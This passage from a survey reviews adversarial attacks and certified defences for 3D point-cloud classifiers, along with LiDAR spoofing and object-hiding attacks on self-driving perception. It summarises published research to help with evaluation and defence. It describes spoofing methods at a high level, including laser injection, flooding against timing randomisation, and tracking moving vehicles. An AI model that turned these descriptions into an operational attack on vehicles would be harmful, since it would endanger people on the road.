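That zero follows from the subset size. Zhang and colleagues ran PointGuard with 256 points per subset to give the two defences similar clean accuracy. At that size, about 73% of the subsets contain at least one of the 50 altered points, which rules out any certificate. With 16 points per subset, fewer than 8% would contain one, but Zhang and colleagues found that very small subsets made PointGuard much less accurate than PointCert on clean clouds.

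The two papers' main results are also hard to compare because their clouds differ in size. 50 points are 0.5% of a cloud in PointCert, while 30 points are 1.5% of one in PointGuard. With 400 groups, PointCert can certify a prediction against at most 100 modified points, or 1% of the cloud, even when the vote is unanimous.

PointCert has a clearer advantage against an attacker who can predict the defence's random choices. When Zhang and colleagues fixed PointGuard's random seed and derived a deterministic guarantee, its certified accuracy was low, because in the worst case a single added point could affect every subset. An attacker who knows PointCert's hash function can choose which group a new point joins, but the point still affects only that group.

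### When every point moves

The guarantees of both voting schemes hold only if the attacker alters a limited number of points. If an attacker moves every point slightly, as PGD usually does, every subset changes and neither guarantee applies.

Randomised smoothing covers this case. It adds random noise to every coordinate, classifies many noisy copies, and takes a vote. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the top two classes have vote shares $p_A$ and $p_B$, the label can't change under any total $L_2$ displacement below

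$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains why this holds for any classifier. A small shift of the input changes the distribution of noisy copies only a little, so the vote share at the original input is enough to bound the share at the shifted one.

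With $\sigma = 0.1$ and shares of 90% and 10%, $R$ is about 0.128. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over 1,024 points, moves each point by 0.4% of the object's radius.

Smoothing scored 0% in the main comparisons in both *PointGuard* and *PointCert*, largely because of how the papers convert its certified distance $R$ into a number of arbitrarily modified points. For ModelNet40, both divide $R^2$ by 12, so certifying even one point requires $R$ to be at least 3.46. Liu and colleagues used $\sigma = 0.5$, which would have given an $R$ of only about 1.5 even if all of 10,000 noisy copies had agreed. Smoothing is a poor defence against a few points moved a long way, but the zeros don't measure its value against small shifts of the whole cloud.

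### Rotations, twists and other deformations

Rotating an object can move its points much farther than smoothing the coordinates can certify. *3DeformRS* (Pérez et al., 2022) applies the noise to the parameters of the deformation instead. For rotation about one axis, it classifies the object at many random angles between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$ and takes the most common label. That label is guaranteed not to change under any further rotation up to $\lambda(p_A - p_B)$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the vote shares of the top two labels. With $\lambda = 30°$ and vote shares of 90% and 10%, the guarantee covers rotations up to 24°.

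Pérez and colleagues certified ordinary networks against rotation, translation, shearing, twisting, tapering, general linear changes of shape and Gaussian noise. They used 1,000 samples and accepted a 0.1% chance of error. The table gives the average certified radius on ModelNet40, in radians for the rotations and as total $L_2$ displacement for the noise. For the three-axis rotation, the radius limits the sum of the angles.

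| Network | Vertical axis | Three axes | Noise on every point |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 2.64 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| PointNet++ | 1.45 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| DGCNN | 1.29 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| CurveNet | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.08 |

PointNet's average certified rotation around the vertical axis is 2.64 radians, or about 151°, but this version was trained on objects rotated around that axis. When the object may also tilt, the average falls to 12°. A network certified against large deformations of one kind may therefore be certified against only small deformations of a closely related kind.

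An earlier verifier, 3DCertify, from *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (2021), bounds the network's output mathematically, without sampling. On clouds of 1,024 points, it certified 37.1% of the correctly classified objects against a 3° rotation, compared with 100% for 3DeformRS. These figures reflect slightly different guarantees, since 3DCertify's covers the network itself, while 3DeformRS's covers a vote over many rotated copies and has a small chance of error.

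Two other papers extend smoothing. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) uses versions of PointNet and DGCNN whose predictions don't change when the whole object rotates or shifts, which lets the proof cover larger displacements. *COMMIT* (2024) certifies systems that combine several sensors to locate objects, by adding noise to the inputs and taking the median of each output.

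### FreqCert and the certificates of 2025 and 2026

Zhou, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, tried to extend voting defences to attacks that move every point. Their defence, FreqCert, uses graph frequencies, as the GSDA attack does. It finds the frequency at which each point responds most strongly, uses these frequencies to sample 32 overlapping groups of 128 points, and takes a majority vote over the groups' predicted classes. On ModelNet40 they report some certified accuracy up to a total displacement of 0.12, whereas smoothing certified nothing beyond 0.02.

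FreqCert's smoothing baseline used $\sigma = 0.5$, which is half the object's radius on every coordinate. Three years earlier, Pérez and colleagues had chosen the noise level more carefully and certified an average of 0.10 with DGCNN. FreqCert's advantage may therefore come mostly from comparison with a badly tuned baseline. The earlier work also contradicts FreqCert's claim to be the first certificate for point clouds under continuous $L_2$ changes.

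More seriously, FreqCert argues that a small displacement keeps every point in its original group, and concludes from this that every group keeps its vote. But the points have still moved, and the classifier reads their coordinates, so a group's vote can change. PointGuard's argument works because the untouched subsets are identical before and after the attack, whereas FreqCert may have no identical groups. The proof also relies on $2x + x^2 < x/2$, which is false for every positive $x$. Unless someone repairs the argument, FreqCert's figures shouldn't count as certified accuracy.

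Even a sound certificate up to 0.12 would not cover the extended GSDA attack, whose $L_2$ change on PointNet was 0.15. Zhou and colleagues report more than 70% accuracy under PGD at a displacement of 1.0, but this is a test result, open to the same doubts as any purifier's score.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that give both a label and its certificate in one forward pass, rather than thousands. Their outputs can change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the input. If each class score can change by no more than the input does, and the top two scores are 0.2 apart, then moving the input by less than 0.1 cannot change the label. The tutorial covers neural networks in general, and a point-cloud classifier would need such a bound on every layer.

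### Attacks outside the proof

Even when a certificate is sound, an attacker can make changes that its guarantee doesn't cover. The HiT-ADV attack, for instance, moves whole regions of an object smoothly, so a guarantee that holds only for a limited number of altered points offers almost no protection against it. Simple random sampling, which resembles PointGuard's first step but lacks the vote and proof, did badly against HiT-ADV. New ways to go beyond these guarantees also keep appearing. For example, Nampoothiry and colleagues treat changes to an object's topology as a separate threat model.

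Preprocessing before the vote can also break a guarantee. If a system scaled each incoming cloud to fit a sphere of radius 1 before running PointGuard or PointCert, one distant added point would pull all the others toward the centre, and the voting scheme would receive a cloud in which every point had changed. An outlier filter before the vote would cause a similar problem, because decoys can shift its threshold. A designer can avoid the scaling problem by rescaling each subset separately. The rescaling then counts as part of the classifier, and the proofs allow any classifier.

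A certificate also does not show that a cloud is clean. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) made large but visually subtle changes to images, and certified classifiers gave the changed images both a wrong label and a strong certificate. The certificates were correct, since nearby images did get the same wrong label, but the attacker had already gone beyond the limit. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) uses certificates to guide an attack, because a certificate gives a minimum distance to the nearest change of label. The median change made by its attack was more than 10% smaller than that of similar attacks. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness "does not (yet) imply model security".

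A defender can reply that a partial guarantee still permanently rules out a defined class of attacks, including some that change only a single point. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, adding or modifying a single point out of 10,000 substantially reduced an undefended network's accuracy. An adaptive attack reduced DUP-Net's accuracy to zero, but no attack that modifies up to 30 points can reduce PointGuard's accuracy below 69.7%.

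The value of a certified guarantee depends on whether its limit matches a real restriction on the attacker. A limit on the number of altered points is of little use against someone who can edit the whole file, since moving every point is as easy as moving ten. It is more useful when the attacker has to make a physical scanner record each false point.

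## LiDAR spoofing and the checks built to detect it

An attacker on a real road usually can't edit the point cloud directly, so they shine a laser into the car's LiDAR to make it record false points. This limits how many points they can place and where, and several defences rely on those limits. But the number of points an attacker could inject rose from about 200 in 2020 to more than 6,000 in 2023, while newer sensors made it much harder to control where the points land.

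### How false points get into a scan

A LiDAR fires a laser pulse in a known direction and times the echo. If the echo arrives after time $t$, the distance is

$$d = \frac{ct}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. An echo after 100 nanoseconds means an object 15 metres away. If the sensor accepts an attacker's pulse instead of the true echo, the arrival time of that pulse sets the distance, and an error of one nanosecond moves the point by 15 centimetres.

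An attacker can move a point only along the line of the laser. Many sensors keep only the strongest return in each direction, so each false point replaces a real one. The attacker can place points in front of the car to form an object that isn't there, or hide a real object by moving its points elsewhere.

These attacks target object detectors, which search a whole scene and draw a box around each object they find. Nobody inspects the point cloud by eye, so the attacker doesn't need to keep the changes small. The threat model limits what the attacker's equipment can do, usually by capping the number of false points and the width of the area they cover.

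### Fake cars made from a few dozen points

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, attacked Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. They first replayed patterns from earlier spoofing work, but none produced a false obstacle. The false points covered only about 8° of the view, which is too narrow to represent a car just ahead.

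Optimising the spoofed points' positions with full knowledge of the detector succeeded only 30% of the time, because the optimisation often got stuck in poor solutions. Adding a broad search over positions raised the success rate to about 75%. In Apollo's simulator, the false obstacle made a moving car brake suddenly and kept another waiting at a traffic light indefinitely.

Sixty spoofed points were enough to make a detector report a car that wasn't there, although a real car at that distance returns about 2,000. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) examined why in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*. A car that is far away or partly hidden returns few points, so detectors learn to accept sparse cars without checking whether anything is hiding the rest of the car. An attacker can exploit this by copying the points of a partly hidden car and placing them on open road 5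 to 8 metres ahead.

This attack requires no knowledge of the detector. With more than 60 spoofed points, it succeeded over 80% of the time on three detectors of different designs. All 20 patterns that the 2019 method optimised to fool Apollo failed on the other two. Training on spoofed scenes reduced the success rate only slightly, from 83.6% to 70.1% on one detector and from 88.3% to 79.7% on another. It also made both detectors much worse at finding heavily occluded real cars.

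### CARLO and sequential view fusion

Sun and colleagues proposed two defences based on the missing check. The first, CARLO, examines each box that the detector reports and asks whether its contents block the laser as a solid car would. It counts the points in front of the box, inside it and behind it, and computes

$$g = \frac{N_{\text{behind}}}{N_{\text{front}} + N_{\text{inside}} + N_{\text{behind}}}$$

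Suppose 2,000 pulses travel towards a box and all of them return an echo. A real car might stop 1,900 and let 100 past, so the fraction that gets past is $g = 0.05$. If the car is fake and consists of only 60 false points, the other 1,940 pulses hit whatever is behind it, and $g = 0.97$. When this ratio is inconclusive, CARLO runs a slower check on how much of the box's volume is empty space.

The second defence, sequential view fusion, builds the check into the detector. One network processes the scene as viewed from the sensor's position, where gaps in a false car are easy to see, and scores how likely each point is to belong to a vehicle. The main detector then receives the points with their scores. This requires retraining and slightly lowers accuracy on real cars.

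| Defence | Mean attack success | Success with the most points allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 80% | – |
| CARLO | 5.5% | below 9.5% |
| Sequential view fusion | 2.3% | below 4.5% |

Both results assume an attacker who can inject no more than 200 points within a horizontal angle of 10°, the most that Sun and colleagues had achieved with their own equipment.

Sun and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks. Against CARLO, the attacker tried to shrink the detected box so that it would contain less empty space. Against sequential view fusion, the attacker tried to raise the scores of the false points, but their average stayed below 0.2, compared with about 0.73 for real cars. Both searches could only transform the whole pattern at once, which Sun and colleagues say barely changes the size of the box, so the attack on CARLO had little chance of working. A search that moved each point separately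 would have been a better test.

Within a year, *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) found two weaknesses in CARLO without exceeding the 200-point limit. CARLO had been tested on false cars directly ahead, but it did little better than guessing when the false car was 30 metres away, probably because real cars at that distance return few points too. Placing false points behind a real car also raises $g$, which may lead CARLO to reject the car as fake. Distant cars were easier to erase this way.

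### Checking for shadows

A solid object also leaves an empty region behind it, where no laser pulse can reach. Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020), in *Shadow-Catcher*, examined 607 objects in 120 street scenes and found such a shadow behind 597 of them. The length of the shadow follows from similar triangles:

$$l = d_{\text{obj}} \times \frac{h}{H - h}$$

Here $d_{\text{obj}}$ is the distance to the object, $h$ its height and $H$ the height of the sensor. An object 1.5 metres tall and 8 metres from a sensor mounted 2 metres high should cast a shadow 24 metres long.

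Shadow-Catcher looks for points in a thin layer just above the ground where an object's shadow should be. It scores these points, giving the most weight to those near the object or along the shadow's centre line, because stray measurements tend to appear near the edges. If the score is too high, a second classifier decides whether the object is fake or an attacker has put points into a real object's shadow.

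The first stage caught 94% of false cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and wrongly flagged 6.9% of real objects. With about five objects per scene, that is about one false alarm in every three scenes, although the second stage can correct some of them. Hau and colleagues made the false objects by thinning real ones to 200 points and placing them 5 to 8 metres ahead. They describe the attacker as knowing the whole defence, but they did not design these false objects to evade it.

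In an attack designed against the defence's second stage, the attacker tries to make a real object look fake. When the object's shadow was empty, this attack needed at least 200 points, so the defence withstood an attacker limited to 200. But about 14% of real shadows already contained clusters of points, and the attack might need fewer points for some of those.

The 200-point limit also sets the defence's range. A real pedestrian 10 to 15 metres away returns about 207 points on average, so an attacker could imitate one at full density, including the shadow. Hau and colleagues therefore claim protection only up to about 10 metres and acknowledge that "no defense would be viable" if an attacker could match the sensor's density.

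### Hiding real objects

CARLO and Shadow-Catcher both start from the detector's list of objects, so they have nothing to check if an attack keeps a real object off the list. *You Can't See Me* (2022) did this by making an object's points appear so close to the sensor that the sensor's filter discarded them. The attack could remove about 4,000 points, enough to hide a pedestrian.

In *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Hau and Demetriou (2022) reversed the shadow check by searching the scene for empty regions and working out what could have caused them. A hidden pedestrian still blocks the laser, so the ground behind them stays empty even if the detector misses them. Hau and Demetriou report high accuracy in matching shadows to objects. An attack that scatters the pedestrian's points at random could put some of them in the shadow and make it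 harder to recognise.

### Assumptions that failed on both sides

Researchers could inject about 10 points in 2017, 60 in 2019 and 200 in 2020. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) injected more than 6,000 points across more than 80° on the older sensor that nearly all earlier studies had used. They could arrange the points into chosen shapes, with errors of roughly 10 centimetres within a scan and 35 centimetres between scans.

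A real car just ahead returns about 2,000 points across 15°, so an attacker with this equipment can inject a complete car and doesn't need to exploit the detector's tolerance for cars with few points. In the example above, 1,900 false points would bring $g$ down to 0.05, the same as for the real car. Sun and colleagues had already written that once an attacker could inject around 1,500 realistic points, no check at the level of the detector could tell the fake car from a real one, and the car under attack would do better to brake.

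CARLO assumes that solid cars block light and that a spoofer cannot imitate a solid car. The first assumption is physics and will always hold, but the second was based on what a particular spoofer could do in 2020. A certificate that covers at most 200 added points would be outdated for the same reason.

The attackers' assumptions failed too. To place points precisely, an attacker has to predict when the sensor will fire. Sato and colleagues measured injection on seven sensors, and the older model was the only one that allowed chosen shapes. The other first-generation sensor fires two lasers at once, so false points appeared in pairs at equal distances. All five newer sensors had one of two features that manufacturers had added to stop LiDARs interfering with each other:

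- **Timing randomisation** varies the moment of each pulse, so a false return lands at an unpredictable distance. The typical error ranged from 1.5 to 110 metres, depending on the sensor.
- **Pulse fingerprinting** sends pulses in pairs with a varying gap, and the sensor ignores returns with the wrong gap. On the one such sensor in the tests, at most 113 false points got through.

Sato and colleagues then simulated attacks with these measured errors. On five detectors trained on the same data, timing randomisation cut the success rate of false cars from 80–100% to an average of 16–34%. The training data mattered even more. The table gives success rates against one detector design, PointPillars, trained on five datasets.

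| Training data | Predictable timing | Randomised timing (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |
| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
| Apollo | 88% | 10% |

The Lyft and nuScenes versions reported a car even when only 10 of its points remained, which helps explain why randomisation did so little to protect them. But in some of the successful attacks, the detector may have been reacting to scattered noise rather than a deliberately injected car. The test counted any detected object that overlapped the intended position, however slightly. With the KITTI version, the attack succeeded 2% of the time on the sensor with the smallest timing errors and 60% on the one with the largest, even though larger errors should make it harder to form a car.

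Fingerprinting lowered the success of false-car attacks by only 3% on average, because 100 points are more than enough to fool a detector that accepts sparse cars. But it lowered the success of removal attacks by 63%, because hiding an object requires displacing nearly all of its points.

Timing randomisation also defeated the 2022 removal attack, which depended on predicting when the sensor fires. Sato and colleagues replaced it with an attack that doesn't need this prediction because it floods the sensor with false returns at random distances. In a physical test, Apollo's detector stopped detecting five real cars for more than ten seconds. Randomisation reduced the new attack's success by 35% on average, much less than fingerprinting did.

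### Attacks on moving vehicles

A stationary sensor is easy to target, and earlier physical tests used approach speeds of at most 5 km/h. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) built a system that tracks a moving LiDAR and keeps the laser aimed at it. A person drove the target car at up to 60 km/h past a pedestrian standing beside the lane, and the attack began from about 110 metres away.

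On a sensor with timing randomisation, the flooding attack hid the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which is the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. Without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian every time between 10 and 40 metres.

A new version of the attack was designed to defeat fingerprinting. In stationary tests on two sensors with fingerprinting, the old version removed at most about 20% of the points in the target area, while the new one removed 96% on one sensor and all of them on the other. Fingerprinting had therefore protected these sensors mainly against an attack that wasn't designed to get past it, as is often the case with software defences.

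The moving test of this second attack is less convincing. The table compares how often the detector missed the pedestrian with no attack and under attack at 60 km/h.

| Distance to pedestrian | Missed without attack | Missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50–70 m | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 68% | 27% |

The attack clearly worked beyond 30 metres. Between 20 and 30 metres it made no measurable difference, because the detector missed the pedestrian half the time even without the attack. Sato and colleagues attribute the falling success rate to equipment that sometimes failed to pick up the target's laser, and they expect better equipment to fix the problem.

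In a separate experiment with a vehicle controlled by driving software, the removal attack made the vehicle hit an inflatable car at 5 km/h, and a false wall made it stop from 15 km/h. The vehicle had an older sensor without either protective feature, and its software detected objects by grouping nearby points rather than using a neural network. Nobody in these experiments attacked a self-driving vehicle at road speed. The system also assumed a straight, flat road and a known sensor height.

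Sato and colleagues recommend stronger randomisation and fingerprinting, but a more complex fingerprint takes more laser pulses per measurement, and eye safety limits the total power. They also suggest that cars slow down when they detect the random pattern that flooding leaves. That should prevent some collisions, although an attacker could still slow traffic at will.

### Defences and attacks of 2026

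Detecting a jamming attack is much easier than recovering the scene it hides. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), the attacked cloud is close to random noise, and no single false point looks different from a real one. A purifier that works on the finished cloud would have almost nothing to restore. The paper proposes rebuilding the scene from the full waveform, the record of returning light that the sensor normally reduces to a distance.

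*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) extends fingerprinting to pulse strength. Under a spoofing attack on a scene with a pedestrian 40 metres away, the prototype kept 73% of its measurements with the new check and none without it. The researchers scanned the scene at only two pulse strengths and applied the check to the recorded data afterwards. The attack came from earlier work and was not adapted to the new check, so an attacker who tried to match the pulse strengths might do better.

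Spoofing can also mislead a vehicle about its own position. Many robots navigate by matching each LiDAR scan to a map they build as they move. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) injects changing patterns that disturb this matching even in cities and indoor spaces, where earlier attacks often failed. The paper's defence compares the estimated movement with readings from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. A laser can't alter those readings, so the check doesn't depend on how many points an attacker can inject. But inertial estimates drift over time, and an attacker might be able to hide a slow enough deviation within that drift.

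*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) considers an attacker who has already put malware inside the LiDAR and activates it remotely with a modulated signal. External spoofing requires precise aim, close timing and continuous contact with the sensor, which are hard to maintain against a moving vehicle. Malware could alter the measurements without any of these. It could also fill in or erase shadows to match the objects it adds or removes, so checks like CARLO and Shadow-Catcher could no longer rely on a limit on the number of false points.

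## Why the cycle repeats, and where the cases differ

Point-cloud attacks and defences take turns, although *3D-ANC* describes the defences as having evolved "in tandem" with attacks. Once researchers publish a defence, often with its code, anyone can search for inputs that defeat it, and the designers can respond only by building a new one.

### Who moves last

A made-up example with two defences and two attacks shows how much the order of moves matters. The table gives each defence's accuracy under each attack.

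| Defence | Attack that leaves stray points | Attack that bends the surface |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier filter | 85% | 15% |
| Surface purifier | 20% | 80% |

A defender who knows which attack is coming can pick the right defence and keep at least 80% accuracy. An attacker who knows which defence is running can pick the right attack and hold accuracy to 20% or less. In general, if $\text{acc}(F,a)$ is the accuracy of defence $F$ under attack $a$, then

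$$\max_F \min_a \text{acc}(F,a) \;\le\; \min_a \max_F \text{acc}(F,a)$$

A static test resembles the right-hand side, where the defender moves last, because the attacks were usually published before the designers tuned their defence. A deployed system corresponds to the left-hand side, where the attacker moves last. Choosing between the two defences by coin toss would guarantee an average of 47.5% in this example, but only until someone found a third attack that fooled both.

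Static scores are also too high for any single defence $F$. Let $S(X)$ be all the clouds that the threat model lets an attacker make from $X$. Robust accuracy under the best possible attack is

$$R(F) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{X' \in S(X)} \mathbf{1}[F(X') = y]\Big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise. Suppose an evaluator runs $m$ attacks $a_1, \dots, a_m$ that all respect the threat model, and measures accuracy $A_i$ under each. Every $a_i(X)$ is just one member of $S(X)$, so

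$$R(F) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_i \mathbf{1}[F(a_i(X)) = y]\Big] \;\le\; \min_i A_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_i A_i$$

Suppose two attacks each fool the network on a different half of the clouds. The average and the lowest accuracy are both 50%, but accuracy falls to 0% if the attacker tries both attacks on every cloud. Adding attacks can lower this per-cloud bound but never raise it. Even so, a long list of attacks may leave it far above $R(F)$ if nobody chose them with $F$ in mind. Many papers use the average, the loosest of the three bounds, as their main result.

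*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) concludes that researchers should test a defence against the strongest attacker who adapts to its design, without artificially limiting the attacker's computing power.

### What point clouds add

Image classifiers have gone through the same cycle, which *Auto-ART* (2026) attributes to how researchers evaluate defences. Researchers test only one distance limit, although real attackers combine several kinds of change. They also mistake gradient masking for robustness and sample randomised defences too few times. All three mistakes are easier to make with point clouds.

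An image attacker changes the values of a fixed set of pixels, whereas a point-cloud attacker can shift, add or drop points. A network that resists one kind of edit may still be vulnerable to another. In *Beyond Defenses*, an undefended network, CurveNet, had 89.3% accuracy when the attacker dropped 100 of 2,048 points, but 0.4% when the attacker added 100.

Researchers also have no agreed measure of how much an attack changes a point cloud, so a defender could judge two attacks equally strong or very different, depending on which one they use. *Generating Adversarial Events* (2026), which applies point-cloud attacks to data from cameras that record changes in brightness, reports three distances for every attack. A single-step attack succeeded about 94% of the time on both PointNet++ and EventMamba. The $L_2$ distances were almost equal, at 43.5 and 44.5, but the Chamfer distance was eleven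 times larger for EventMamba.

A smaller distance from the clean cloud doesn't make a correct label more likely. Li and colleagues, who built the PWAVEP purifier, measured the Chamfer distance between clean clouds and clouds altered by SI-Adv, the attack that slides points along the surface. For PointNet, SOR filtering increased this distance from 0.0006 to 0.0016, yet raised accuracy from 0% to 63.1%. The direction of a change matters more than its size, and the usual distances don't measure direction.

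PointNet is also vulnerable because it relies on a few critical points, though other designs share this weakness less. Liu and colleagues tried an attack that moves at most ten points a long way, which fooled PointNet 56.4% of the time and PointNet++ 9.8%. But an attack on all the points fooled PointNet++ more often than PointNet, 96.4% against 90.1%, so spreading the decision over more points doesn't remove the vulnerability.

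Real scans also vary in how densely they cover a surface, so attackers can disguise their changes as ordinary variation in density. Liu and colleagues confined each point to the small triangle of surface it came from, so the attack could change little except the spacing. It still fooled PointNet 26.0% of the time across all 40 classes. On 16 easily distinguished classes the error rate was 4.3%, so much of the effect probably comes from confusion between similar classes such as chair and stool.

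A defence that treats unusual sampling as an attack will also damage clean scans. In *APC*'s tests, IF-Defense lowered PointNet's accuracy by less than three percentage points on clean ModelNet40 clouds, but from 80.4% to 43.3% on clean ScanObjectNN clouds, which come from real rooms.

Point-cloud systems often include several steps that interrupt gradients, such as neighbour searches, random sampling and outlier removal, even before anyone adds a defence. Image defences usually have to add such steps. A standard gradient attack can therefore fail against an undefended point-cloud system and make it look robust.

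### Why filtering leaves the weakness in place

A system that cleans its input $X'$ with a filter $g$ and classifies the result with $f$ makes a mistake whenever $f$ misclassifies $g(X')$. An attacker can therefore fool $f$ only with clouds that $g$ can produce. That range can't be very narrow, because the system must still accept clean objects with all their normal variation. If $f$ misclassifies clouds close to those objects, an attacker can look for an input that $g$ turns into one of the misclassified clouds.

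Liu and colleagues acknowledged this in 2019, although they considered point clouds easier to defend than images. They pointed out that removing outliers moves the input away from the decision boundary, the dividing line between two classes, but does not directly change anything the network has learned, so the boundary stays where it was. They reasoned that the boundary must lie too close to ordinary objects, because small changes so often move an object across it.

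The attacks of 2018 left stray points, which statistical outlier removal (SOR) is designed to delete. Li and colleagues observe that SOR became less effective as attacks evolved. PWAVEP targets high-frequency changes instead, but these may also prove specific to the attacks of their time, the early 2020s.

### Three accounts of the underlying vulnerability

In 2014 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed that networks are fragile because they behave almost linearly over short distances and have very many inputs. For a linear score with weights $w_i$, an attacker who may change each coordinate by $\epsilon$ can shift the score by

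$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

A cloud of 1,024 points has 3,072 coordinates. If every weight has size 0.1 and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the attacker can shift the score by about 3.1, while random changes of the same size typically shift it by about 0.06. This helps explain why networks tolerate noise but fail under attack, and why an attack can succeed without moving any point far enough for SOR to remove it.

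But linearity can't be the whole explanation. Against an exactly linear classifier, a single step along the gradient would work as well as any multi-step attack that changes the input by the same amount. In Liu and colleagues' tests on PointNet, single-step attacks with an average $L_2$ change of 1.0 produced a 39.8% error rate, while attacks that recomputed the gradient ten times produced 74.2% with an average change of 0.6.

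A second account, from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues in 2019, is that training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that a small change can reverse. *Beyond Defenses* suggests that sampling density and viewpoint are such "non-robust features" in point clouds. If so, purifying the input helps only when it removes these patterns, and a classifier trained to rely on them would then lose accuracy. This fits the attacks that change little except the spacing of points. Under this account, we would also expect attacks to transfer well between networks trained on the same data, but only 14.7% of Liu and colleagues' successful iterated attacks on PointNet also fooled PointNet++.

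The main purpose of *Beyond Defenses*, by Alonso, Li and Li (May 2026), is to propose a third account, which they call manifold misalignment. A point can move along an object's surface or off it. Sliding points along the surface hardly changes the shape, so it should hardly change the network's internal features. Alonso and colleagues suspect that networks stretch some of these harmless directions enormously. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to position, they measure the distortion by

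$$\mu = \frac{\sigma_{\max}(J)}{\sigma_{\min}(J)}$$

the ratio of the most stretched direction to the least stretched. With stretches of 50 and 0.5, for example, $\mu$ is 100, and a slide of 0.01 changes the features by 0.5 in one direction and 0.005 in the other.

Their training method, MAPR, gives the network 17 extra numbers per point that describe local curvature and density. It also penalises the network if its predictions change when an object is slightly rotated and jittered:

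$$L_{\text{cons}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{D(p, q)}{\|\Phi(X) - \Phi(X')\|^2 + \epsilon}\right]$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between the predictions $p$ and $q$ for the two versions, $\Phi$ is the set of extra numbers, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty is largest when the prediction changes but the local geometry does not.

The table gives each network's average accuracy over eight attacks and its lowest accuracy under any one of them, both as percentages. The first three columns are for ModelNet40, and none of the systems used SOR.

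| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | MAPR | MAPR on ScanObjectNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 37.9 / 2.4 | 44.2 / 7.5 | 53.1 / 23.1 | 22.8 / 1.5 |
| PointNet++ | 42.6 / 9.3 | 49.1 / 11.9 | 69.9 / 47.5 | 37.5 / 14.0 |
| DGCNN | 45.6 / 7.5 | 66.0 / 42.6 | 65.7 / 43.6 | 32.3 / 7.2 |
| CurveNet | 66.2 / 0.4 | 71.5 / 2.2 | 74.1 / 42.3 | 42.6 / 2.9 |
| PointMLP | 42.9 / 6.3 | 56.6 / 10.2 | 72.6 / 50.9 | 38.6 / 6.2 |

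MAPR raised every network's lowest score on ModelNet40, often by a lot. On real scans, each network still had 14% accuracy or less under at least one attack. The table's averages can be misleading, since undefended CurveNet averages 66.2% but has almost no accuracy under one attack.

These results don't show that misalignment causes the vulnerability. Alonso and colleagues never measured $\mu$, so nobody knows whether MAPR lowers it or whether networks with a high $\mu$ are easier to fool. A network that stretched every direction a thousandfold would have the ideal ratio of 1 and still be very fragile. The jitter used in training also moves points off the surface, so MAPR may work mainly by training networks to tolerate noise.

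Part of MAPR's gain may come from gradient masking. One of the eight attacks, T-PGD, takes its gradients from other networks, while ordinary PGD uses those of the network under attack. On DGCNN, MAPR raised accuracy under PGD with an $L_\infty$ budget from 7.5% to 50.2%, but under T-PGD only from 39.2% to 47.2%. With MAPR, T-PGD was more successful than PGD on all five networks. The extra features come from a nearest-neighbour graph, and neighbour searches may already have hidden gradients in adversarially trained DGCNN. No one has tested this with an attack designed against MAPR.

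The three accounts are compatible, and all of them place the problem in the classifier. Cleaning the input doesn't address it.

### Incentives to stop testing early

The designers of a defence have the most to lose from a strong attack on it, and other researchers gain little from finding one. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that academics typically don't regard breaking a single defence as a research contribution, so attack papers tend to break eight to thirteen at once. A weak defence may therefore go unbroken for years before one of these papers includes it.

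Carlini and colleagues searched ten years of papers and found 1,652 that possibly concerned defences against adversarial examples. They count just over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work proved ineffective, while *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) puts the number above fifty. On either count, most defences have probably never faced an independent adaptive attack. Checking them also takes a lot of work. Carlini and colleagues could run the code from only 46 of 211 varied defence papers with public code. The rest usually failed because of outdated libraries or missing instructions.

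This evidence comes from images and shows weak incentives rather than anyone's motives, but point-cloud papers fit the pattern. An attack reduced DUP-Net to 0% accuracy in 2020, yet *APC* listed it in 2026 with an average of 72.3% on PointNet. An old defence that still scores well under static attacks is a convenient baseline, because a new defence can beat it by a few percentage points without being tested against an adaptive attack.

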